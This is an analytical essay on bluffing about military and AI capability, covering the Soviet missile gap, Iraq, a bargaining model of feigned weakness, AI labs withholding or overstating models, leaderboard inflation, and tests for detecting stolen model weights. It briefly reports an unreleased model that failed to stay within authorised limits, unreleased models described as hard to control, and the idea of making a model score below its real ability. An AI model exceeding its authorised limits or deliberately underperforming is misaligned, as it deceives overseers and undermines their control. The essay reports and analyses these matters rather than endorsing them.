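The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the last of these estimates and confirms the figure of 10 to 25. Even the low end of that range was more than twice the real number. But the same document predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted about 250, and the actual number was 91.

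Khrushchev's words caused only part of the error. His claims worried the White House and Congress, which led the CIA to schedule three major estimates for late 1959, and they encouraged analysts to assume that production was under way. But the forecasts were so high mostly because the Soviets kept testing the R-7, and analysts assumed they would deploy it widely, as the United States would probably have done. But the missile was huge, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In the September 1961 estimate, analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few R-7 sites and wait for a better missile. If that date is right, Khrushchev announced serial production at about the time he gave up on a large force, or soon after.

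The analysts did not rely on Khrushchev's word alone. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts advising the CIA dropped the earlier belief in a crash programme, because the Soviets had carried out 15 tests since the panel's last meeting, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel still thought the Soviets might deploy 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

### Why observers believed him

Khrushchev's claims were more convincing than unsupported assertions because he tied them to expensive space launches. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, which an R-7 had launched, and in September 1959 another R-7 sent a probe to the Moon. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, made the same connection in February 1959, when he told the party congress that a Soviet rocket was carrying a pennant around the Sun and asked what other proof anyone needed.

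The space launches were the most impressive evidence for Khrushchev's claim. They proved that the Soviet Union could build a very powerful rocket, but not how many it had, and they gave little indication of whether one could hit a city. The R-7 was good at launching satellites partly because it was so large, but its size was also one reason the Soviets deployed too few as weapons to make the claim true.

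The Soviets had already seen observers overestimate a force from a small sample. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, they apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand in different formations at an air display in 1955, making it look as if they had at least 20. American analysts knew that an air force can never put all its aircraft in the air at once, and concluded that there might be 40, four times the real number. Counting aircraft at the 1947 flypast, by contrast, had led Western observers to the truth about the copied B-29.

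The Soviets could exaggerate their missile force without displaying it, because secrecy prevented anyone from checking. The monitoring service found only one Soviet article that gave figures for the missile itself, a range of more than 8,000 km and an error of 10 to 20 km, and no senior official repeated them. American U-2 spy planes could photograph only parts of the country. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how Air Force analysts insisted that large numbers of missiles might be in areas that no aircraft had covered. Malinovsky helped their case by remarking that rocket sites were far easier to hide than airfields, which would explain a failure to find any.

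Better photographic coverage plainly made it much harder to believe in a large hidden force, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the Soviets had 96 launchers in 12 complexes of eight, scattered at random over the likely areas, and that analysts recognised every complex they photographed. If the photographs covered a tenth of those areas, the chance of missing all 12 complexes would be 0.9¹², or about 28%, so an analyst who had found nothing could reasonably go on believing in the missiles. If the photographs covered half, the chance would fall to about 1 in 4,000. The September 1961 estimate claimed good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. These odds are only illustrative, because the 10% is invented and real sites follow railways rather than being scattered at random.

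Apart from coverage, analysts had good evidence against a large Soviet programme, but they gave it too little weight. American contractors had told the CIA what it took to deploy missiles, and its analysts calculated that a force of 500 would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers. They could find no sign of such a workforce. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed some 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam. Yet that August, Dulles still thought the best guess was a Soviet force of 400 by mid-1963.

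The Air Force and opposition senators also had reasons to prefer a high estimate of Soviet missiles. The Air Force wanted thousands of new missiles of its own, and the senators wanted to show that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned of a "gap" in which American missiles would lag far behind Soviet ones, with the worst years from 1960 to 1964. He cited General James Gavin and later made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

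Air & Space Forces Magazine goes too far in stating that Kennedy knew all along, from CIA and military briefings, that the missile gap did not exist. Day shows that Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960, but the official estimate at the time predicted that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers within a year. If Dulles kept to that estimate, he also overstated the Soviet force, though by less than those who claimed there was a gap.

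The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in low estimates of the Soviet missile force. They gave the lowest figures, and in June 1961 their estimate of "a few" came closest to the truth. They may have judged the evidence better, or the estimate that suited them may have happened to be more accurate.

### Plan or boasting

Horelick and Rush (1965) treat Khrushchev's missile claims as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West. Their study for the RAND Corporation, *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, compares what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done. Mihalka, who relies heavily on their work, reaches the same conclusion.

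The wording supports them. Khrushchev said first that production was "set up", then "organized" and then "mastered", as if reporting the stages of a real programme. The speeches were also edited. When another official, Dmitri Ustinov, told the 1959 party congress that several types of ICBM were in serial production, TASS sent out his words, but later versions used a vaguer phrase about rockets of all types. The Soviet Union then had only one type of ICBM, so the original claim could have embarrassed it.

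Other evidence suggests that Khrushchev liked to boast. Mihalka himself is puzzled that the Soviets built no dummy missiles, a standard trick in their own military writing. He suggests that they thought American aircraft could not photograph the sites, or that the claims made at the top never reached the people who would have had to build the dummies. In 1956, a year after the misleading air display, the Soviets deliberately played down their bomber force by showing a visiting American general, Nathan Twining, just seven heavy bombers and some old factories. By April 1959 no other member of the ruling Presidium had publicly mentioned ICBM production. When Khrushchev told Senator Hubert Humphrey that the missile had a range of 14,000 km, the Soviet press left the remark out.

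These facts are easiest to explain if Khrushchev boasted on his own initiative and officials then dealt with the consequences. He knew how few missiles he had, so he was deceiving people deliberately. But a government carrying out a planned deception would surely have spent a little money on plywood dummy missiles. In Bell and Whaley's terms, he showed something false using only words, and relied on secrecy to hide how small the force really was.

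### What he wanted and what he got

Militarily, the claims were obviously meant to make Washington more careful. American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases all around it, while Soviet bombers could do much less in return. In November 1957 Khrushchev told the American publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr. that any new war would immediately reach American soil. The United States did not attack, but there is little reason to think it would have done so otherwise, so nobody can say how much the claims contributed.

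In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a new arrangement for Germany, and he made his claims about serial production of missiles while the deadline was running. NATO held together and his campaign over Berlin, as Parkinson and Potter put it, "withered away". The claims may have frightened people in the West, but they did not move Western governments on Berlin, the issue he cared about most.

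He also hoped to save money. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men, and said in the same speech that the country had enough nuclear weapons and rockets to destroy any attacker. Soviet generals and the Soviet public also heard these claims, and a large missile force was his best argument to them for a smaller army.

Much of what Khrushchev said about Europe, at least, was true. In the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries. But the record of his statements shows that he also kept talking about missiles of intercontinental range, as Mihalka points out in reply to writers who argue that he was merely advertising the medium-range force. The medium-range missiles still made the threat to America's allies credible, and perhaps made his intercontinental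 claims easier to believe.

Khrushchev had to weigh these gains against an American missile build-up that fear of a missile gap had helped bring about. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) adds that the supposed gap influenced the very close election of 1960 and set patterns in the arms race that lasted beyond the Cold War. Exaggerating a capability encourages a rival to prepare for the force described, and Khrushchev did not have that force to counter the American preparations.

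### How the bluff ended

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected missile base in the north. Eisenhower stopped the flights, and for a few months Washington could see less. In August a satellite from the American Corona programme brought back the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. Another Corona satellite photographed Plesetsk in December. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but each mission covered far more ground.

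Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, confirmed what the satellites suggested. In the spring of 1961 he told his British and American contacts that the missile gap was a hoax and that the ICBM programme hardly existed. His account weakened the assumption that the Soviets were deploying the R-7 in quantity, but the CIA did not rely on his word alone, and the June estimate was still much too high. American monitoring of the test range also showed that two new missiles were replacing the R-7. Photographs taken in June and July then revealed what the new missile sites looked like, so analysts could re-examine places they had suspected for years and rule many out. By September they had better pictures and knew more about what to look for, so they could treat the lack of visible launchers as evidence that few existed.

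Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the Pentagon had seen as early as February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. His boss, Robert McNamara, said so informally to reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead. On 21 October, Gilpatric made the case publicly in a speech to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia.

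In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, Gilpatric listed American weapons, including 600 heavy bombers, and claimed that after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He gave no figure for Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites. Like Truman in 1949, he revealed what the government knew but not how it knew. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, had already told *Washington Post* readers in September that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs.

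The administration wanted the speech to warn Moscow over Berlin, where the Wall had gone up in August, and to persuade its NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986). Gilpatric flew to Europe straight afterwards and found that the published facts made his talks with the British, Italian and German defence ministers easier.

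Soviet leaders did not admit that they had exaggerated. In January 1962 Malinovsky said that Kennedy had been more or less correct to call the two sides equal. In May Khrushchev insisted that Soviet strength was real and even greater than the West's, but he now counted all the world's peace-loving people as part of it, so satellite photographs could not disprove the claim.

### Whether exposure led to Cuba

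In the same month, during a visit to Bulgaria, Khrushchev thought of secretly putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Mihalka argues that the exposure of Soviet weakness had embarrassed him and threatened his policy, so he needed a quick remedy. He had few ICBMs but plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. The plan called for 40 of them, compared with the 38 ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had at home in mid-1962.

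In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave two motives for sending missiles to Cuba: to protect the island and to equalise the "balance of power". His concern for Cuba was at least partly real. The United States had backed a failed invasion in 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Khrushchev also feared losing Castro to Chinese influence. American missiles in Turkey gave him an example to copy.

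The second motive does not quite prove Mihalka's point. Khrushchev had known about his weakness since 1957, and the Americans' discovery of it did not reduce the number of his missiles. But as long as Washington believed in a large Soviet force, he could get some of the benefit of one without having it, and did not need to risk sending missiles across the Atlantic. The discovery ended that benefit, and the order of events fits this explanation. But none of the evidence shows what he would have done about Cuba if Gilpatric had kept quiet, and the real imbalance was growing every month anyway. Exposure probably made the gamble more attractive without being enough to cause it.

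In Cuba, Khrushchev turned from exaggerating to concealing. He planned to announce the missiles in November, once they were ready. On 11 September, TASS declared that Soviet rockets were so powerful that there was no need to look for sites for them abroad. This used the old exaggeration as cover for a real deployment, but the cover was less effective because its audience no longer believed the exaggeration.

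### Strength when weak, parity when strong

Mihalka's paper, which a member of Reagan's National Security Council staff passed to a colleague in 1983, draws a general rule from this history. Mihalka claims that the Soviets consistently disguised the strength of their intercontinental forces: "when weak, feigning strength; when strong, feigning parity". If this rule held, an observer could infer Moscow's actual strength from the strength it claimed.

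The first half fits the missile claims and the 1955 air display, but not General Twining's 1956 visit, when the Soviets were weak in bombers and tried to look weaker. It also does not fit August 1949, before the period Mihalka covers, when Stalin tested his only bomb and kept quiet about it. In both cases Moscow may have stood to lose more from an American reaction than it could gain from respect.

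The Soviet Union sometimes claimed only parity when it was the weaker side. Mihalka records that the line at the 1959 congress was that the country had "no less force" than the United States, and that in 1962 Malinovsky accepted that the two were equal. An observer who heard Moscow claim parity could not tell from the claim alone whether it was hiding strength or weakness.

The second half is harder to test, because one first has to establish that the Soviet Union was stronger, and Americans were arguing about that when Mihalka wrote. The Soviet Union had more than 1,400 ICBM launchers by 1970, and American forecasts in the 1960s had tended to be too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes the low forecasts to analysts' failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice to match or overtake the United States, which is a simpler explanation than successful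 Soviet understatement.

Mihalka also concedes that little evidence connects Soviet deployments and statements to a programme of deception, and he infers the programme from their pattern. The rule can explain almost anything, because under it a boast is a sign of weakness, a modest statement is a sign of strength, and a government that truthfully claims equality looks like a liar. It is safer to conclude that Moscow's statements about numbers in these years were poor evidence of either strength or weakness.

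### Iraq's failure to prove that it had nothing

Saddam Hussein's Iraq is often described as a later example of the same bluff. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq never convinced the inspectors that it had, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded but found no stockpiles. One explanation is that Saddam deliberately left the matter in doubt, mainly to deter Iran.

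The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), used Iraqi records to argue that much of the doubt had another origin. In 1991 the regime had secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons without inspectors present or proper records. To prove this later, it would have had to admit what it had hidden, and its leaders feared that each admission would bring more suspicion instead of an end to sanctions. Lower-level officials also kept hiding things for fear of blame, sometimes when their superiors wanted them to cooperate.

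Saddam may still have seen some advantage in Iranian uncertainty. But Khrushchev made a claim and relied on secrecy to protect it, whereas Iraq officially denied having the weapons and was not believed. The two cases could look much alike from Washington, since each involved a secretive government with a record of lying, whose statements could not be checked. After 1991 Iraq had good reason to want inspectors to believe it, but its earlier concealment had left it unable to convince them.

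## How AI developers already hold back, restrict and overstate

Most of the known reasons AI developers keep their best models in-house are unrelated to theft. A laboratory hiding a stolen model would be doing so in an industry where holding models back is normal. An observer has to know how honest developers behave to tell that laboratory apart from them.

### Selling less than the best model

A developer can keep a model to itself, release it late, release a smaller version, block some of its skills, or give full access to only a few customers.

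Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it was keeping to itself a model called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, its best model until then. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding and generating data, and Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

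Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on an internal test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Few published figures come closer to measuring a release gap, but this one is rough. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, outscored Mythos 5 with 54.8%, so the test does not simply rank models by general ability. Anthropic also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

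OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI later said it had postponed the model to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Outsiders could see that a version number had been skipped, but they could not tell whether GPT-6.1 was much more capable than its predecessor or only harder to control.

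A late release can have causes outside the developer's control. Companies have sometimes released models late in the European Union and Britain, or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* had to compile data on 375 releases by four companies to find out how far regulation was responsible.

Smaller versions of AI models are so common that customers hardly think of them as restricted. OpenAI sells "mini" and "nano" models, which it describes as smaller and faster variants of its main model. A developer may also train a very large model solely to distil it into cheaper ones, and never sell the original.

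A developer can block particular skills and still release the rest of a model's abilities to the public. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safeguards stopped ordinary users from getting help with advanced cyber operations, and only a small group of testers could use its full cyber capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model under different safeguards. An observer who tests only the more restricted version learns what its users can do, which may be much less than what the model can do.

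### What outsiders can learn about the gap

A developer can have a large release gap without concealing much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reported a "striking leap" on many tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed detailed results and a jump in cyber capabilities before it released the model. Outsiders therefore had a fair idea of what the model could do, even though they could not use it.

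Anthropic chose to publish those results, but outsiders generally know much less about models that developers use only in-house. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such models among the main gaps in public knowledge. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but according to Charnock and colleagues it does not specify which details of that use they must disclose. They recommend that developers disclose how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few relevant tests, and what share of internal computing they take up. They warn, though, that a rival that learns of a big shift towards internal use may speed up its own work.

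The capability gap between a developer's internal and public models can also change while the release delay stays the same. Suppose a developer always releases its best model four months after its staff start using it. If capability on some measure doubles every eight months, the internal model is about 1.4 times as capable as the public one. If the doubling time falls to four months, the internal model is twice as capable.

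The gap also affects later public models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, because a company can use its best system to develop the next one. Public models may therefore improve quickly because of a model that outsiders have never seen.

### Showing results while keeping the model

In October 2026, OpenAI displayed the capability of an unreleased model by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had produced. Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

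An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, used a research version of Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Exame, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had formally verified the proof.

Such results are much better evidence than an announcement, because a developer cannot fake a correct proof of something nobody had proved before. They come close to Holmes's ideal of showing a capability while hiding the method. But a rival can't learn from a finished proof how many attempts failed, how much computing they took, or how much the mathematicians contributed. The rival also learns little about the model's other skills, such as breaking into computers.

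Claims without such results are harder to judge. On 24 November 2026 Axios published a report based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, they described unreleased models that significantly exceeded the public ones and were hard to control. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones. Another option was limited access for business, science and mathematics, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

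The number of sources makes it likely that both companies have models well ahead of their public ones, but the report doesn't measure how far ahead. Some of the sources want development to slow down, which may lead them to emphasise how powerful the models are. The companies also have a reason to let people believe the models are powerful, because investors may take a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell as a sign that it is very good. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that, within two weeks, both companies warned about fast progress in AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

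In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the policy analyst Dean Ball points out that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs them money. If observers already know that a model exists, withholding it can therefore be a costly signal of how seriously the developer takes a danger. Withholding cannot itself prove that the model exists, because a company with no such model loses no sales by claiming to withhold one.

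### When a strong side gains by looking weak

Fearon explains why a strong state may need a costly signal to prove its strength. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) asks why a state that could send such a signal might choose not to.

His main example is China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950 the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in North Korea faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into the country. The soldiers marched over mountain roads, hid during the day, and had orders to stand motionless if aircraft appeared. General MacArthur attacked on 24 November, and the Chinese counter-attack defeated his offensive.

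China apparently wanted to keep the United Nations forces from taking all of North Korea, and openly showing its army might have persuaded them to stop. But if that had failed, the Americans would have been ready, and their aircraft might have destroyed much of the Chinese army before it could fight. China therefore had reason to look weak in case bargaining failed, even though looking strong might have helped it bargain.

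Slantchev's model uses the same basic bargaining game as Fearon's, except that the holder makes the demand and the observer doesn't know whether the holder is strong or weak. If the observer chooses war, it also decides whether to make extra preparations. In an invented example, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and preparing lowers the observer's by another 0.2.

| | Holder's chance of winning against an unprepared observer | Holder's chance against a prepared observer |
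|---|---|---|
| Strong holder | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weak holder | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Preparing reduces a strong holder's chance of winning by 0.3, which is worth more than it costs. It reduces a weak holder's chance by only 0.1, which is worth less. The observer will therefore prepare only if it thinks the holder is sufficiently likely to be strong. The threshold is

q* = (k − b_w) / (b_s − b_w)

where k is the cost of preparing, and b_s and b_w are the reductions for a strong and a weak holder. Here q* is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.5.

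In the outcome Slantchev studies, a strong holder demands either 0.8 or 0.7. The observer rejects a demand for 0.8 a quarter of the time and then fights prepared, so a strong holder that makes this demand can expect 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.7. A weak holder would average only 0.65 from it, so it demands 0.7 instead, which the observer always accepts. A strong holder can therefore expect 0.7 from either demand, and sometimes chooses the smaller one.

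If p is the observer's initial estimate of the chance that the holder is strong, a strong holder poses as weak with probability

(1 − p)q* / [p(1 − q*)]

When p, the observer's initial estimate that the holder is strong, is 80%, strong holders pose as weak 25% of the time. Seeing the smaller demand then lowers the observer's estimate only to 50%, because some of the holders who make it are strong. If strong holders posed as weak more often, the observer would start preparing against modest demands too, and posing would no longer work.

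The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | How often a strong holder poses as weak |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The observer's initial estimate is 60% instead of 80% | 67% |
| Preparing costs 0.22 instead of 0.2 | 38% |
| A strong holder's chance against a prepared observer is 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 50% |
| A strong holder's chance against an unprepared observer is 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 13% |

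The last row is surprising, because a strong holder with more to gain from surprise attempts it less often. The observer also has more to lose by being surprised, so it prepares on weaker suspicion. (In the 2009 version, Slantchev's wording reverses the effect of the observer's initial suspicion, but his formula gives the result in the second row.)

In this example the pose never leads to war. With other numbers, a strong holder would rather fight an unprepared observer than accept the smaller share, so it makes the modest demand partly hoping that the observer will reject it.

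A strong holder may also find its strength hard to hide. Slantchev argues that democracies are at a disadvantage because open political debate reveals how determined their leaders are. He concedes that by November 1950 it may have been too late to avoid war, which makes Korea a better illustration of his model than a test of it.

An AI company's rivals can respond to its progress by buying chips, hiring researchers or asking governments for export controls. A developer that fears these responses may prefer to look a year behind, and it can even make a model score below its real ability in tests. But it also needs to attract investors and customers, and its staff may reveal what it has built. A modest release therefore doesn't prove modest capability, though appearing to be behind will cost a company that needs to raise money.

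### Making a model look better or cheaper than it is

Developers have also led the public to overestimate what they can do. In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek said that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

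In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, many people took the figure of about $6 million as the full cost of catching up with the leading American companies. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. Both figures can be right, because buying all those servers costs far more than renting some of them for one training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had trained a comparable model for a few tens of millions of dollars. If so, DeepSeek's saving was real but much smaller than the headlines suggested, though Amodei was a competitor who also wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China.

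Outsiders could partly check DeepSeek's claim from the published details. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Dividing that by the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is roughly a third of the chip's maximum speed in a common number format, which is plausible for a well-run project. The calculation supports the figure for the final run, but it relies on DeepSeek's own token count and doesn't measure spending on failed experiments.

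The episode resembles Khrushchev's claims about "serial production", in that the public heard more than the words strictly meant. DeepSeek, however, had printed the necessary qualification beside its figure. The exaggeration came mostly from people who repeated the number without it. (Whether DeepSeek also learned from American models' answers is a separate dispute, about copying.)

Meta misled people in a different way when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. It advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But an unreleased, experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that score, which Meta disclosed only in small print. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

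Researchers later counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the leaderboard before the launch. Testing many versions can inflate the best score even if nobody tunes any of them for the leaderboard. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that score overstates how good its model is, even though the score is real.

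An older case, Reflection 70B, shows how hard it can be to distinguish a mistake from a fraud. In September 2024 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced this adapted version of Meta's Llama as the world's best open model. Independent testers who ran the published weights got much worse results than he had claimed. Shumer blamed problems with the upload and gave testers online access to a version that did better, but they could not see which model was producing the answers. Some suspected it was a competitor's model, which Shumer's partner, Sahil Chaudhary, denied. The next month Chaudhary reported that an error in the testing code had inflated some scores, including a mathematics score that fell from about 80% to about 71% when corrected.

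In the last two cases, outsiders found the problem because they could test a released model. If a developer claims to have an excellent model but will not release it, outsiders have nothing to test. They also have to allow for carelessness, since a developer that has misread its own results may believe its exaggerated claims.

### Several reasons for the same release

Some researchers inside and outside the companies expect developers to hold back more. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release.

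Twelve interviewees thought companies would want to preserve a competitive advantage. Ten mentioned limited computing power, because chips serving customers cannot be used for research at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned the risk that dangerous or valuable capabilities would spread. But ten mentioned the need to earn money and satisfy investors as a reason to release models. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers sought out people who had worked on AI self-improvement, so the answers are more useful as a list of motives than as a measure of how common each one is.

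These motives can easily lead to the same decision. Suppose a developer releases a small version of its best model. Its safety staff may support this because the small version is less useful to criminals, its finance staff because it is cheaper to run, and its strategists because competitors can learn less from it. One interviewee gave both cost and the risk of distillation as reasons companies would not sell their largest models. A developer that announces only the safety reason may be telling the truth but omitting the reason that decided the matter.

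Model 2 is a real example. Zvi suggests that it may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may not want to help others move faster. Anthropic's explanation is that it often trains exploratory models, which is compatible with all three possibilities.

A restricted release is therefore very weak evidence of theft. Suppose that 5 in 100 developers with strong models have stolen one, that 95% of the thieves release only a restricted version, and that 80% of the honest developers do the same. Thieves then make up 4.75 out of every 80.75 developers with restricted releases, or about 6%. Seeing such a release should raise an observer's suspicion by only about one percentage point. To learn more, the observer would need evidence that honest developers are unlikely to produce, such as signs in the model of where it came from.

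## How the origin of an AI model can come to light

An observer can learn much more about a model's origin from signs in the model itself than from the way its developer releases it. Suppose again that 5 in 100 developers with strong models have stolen one. If a test correctly flags 88% of stolen models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a positive result raises the chance of theft from 5% to about 82%. Researchers have published tests with roughly these error rates, though mostly for small models that nobody had tried to disguise.

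Displaying a stolen model is risky for the thief because the victim can then test it. While the model stays in-house, the victim can learn of it only from spies, talkative employees or traces of the break-in. Once the thief sells access, the victim can buy it under another name and query the model. If the thief publishes the weights, anyone can download and keep them, so tests that haven't been invented yet could also expose the theft.

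### Comparing two sets of weights

The best evidence comes from comparing the suspect model's weights with the original's. A model's weights start as random numbers, which training gradually adjusts. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they learn from the same text. A copy that someone has trained further usually keeps much of the original's pattern of weights.

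*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models are related. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. Which unit does which job depends on the random values the model starts with, so unit 500 in one model usually resembles unit 500 in a copy, but would resemble unit 500 in an unrelated model only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original numbering. Even with ten units in a layer, the pairs from two unrelated models would follow the numbering exactly about once in 3.6 million comparisons.

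The Stanford team tried this on 21 published models of the same design, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta had used for the original model, Llama 2. The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not identify them as related.

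The test produces a p-value, the chance that two unrelated models would match at least this well. An investigator who accepts only p-values below 1% will wrongly flag about 1 in 100 unrelated pairs. This error rate is guaranteed whatever data the models were trained on, but the test can miss a disguised copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version, which still detected a copy after they had retrained some of its layers from scratch. This version's error rate has no mathematical guarantee, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs were close to what chance would produce.

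The team also applied the simpler test to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and confirmed that it derived from Llama 2. This was possible because both models' weights were public. If a thief kept the stolen model's weights private, even the victim could not run this test.

A match also doesn't show how the two models are related. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe a test that found every related model in a public benchmark at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but they say it can't yet reconstruct the models' family tree. A developer accused of copying a rival may have started from the same free model as the rival. The victim of a real theft would need its own training records to rule this out.

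### Testing a model by asking it questions

When a developer sells only access to a model, outsiders have to infer its origin from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives a suspect model and its possible parent the same random scraps of text and counts how often both continue with the same token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers measure the suspect's agreement with a set of other models as well. They conclude that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any of the others.

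The study covered more than 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged really were derived. The second figure depends on how many of the tested models were derived, so it is not a false-alarm rate. If derived models were rarer, a larger share of the flagged models would be flagged wrongly.

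Using more prompts caught more copies, but a larger share of the accusations were wrong. Suppose a suspect model agrees with an unrelated model 50% of the time and with the next most similar one 47% of the time. That three-point gap could easily be chance with 500 prompts, but with 3,000 it is statistically significant, and the test identifies the unrelated model as the parent. The resemblance is real, but it may come from similar training data. The share of correct accusations also fell when Nikolić and colleagues used only four comparison models, picked at random, to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other.

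Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, rely on shared mistakes instead. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which text descends from which. Correct answers are poor evidence of copying, because any good model gives them. The Oxford team therefore looks for multiple-choice questions to which the original model confidently gives the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. It then tests the suspect model on 40 of these questions.

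In one example, the original was a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A version of it tuned to follow instructions chose the same answer on 39 of the 40 questions. A separately developed Qwen model matched the original on 10, about as many as guessing among four options would produce. On 40 random questions, the two models matched it on 32 and 21, a much less useful difference.

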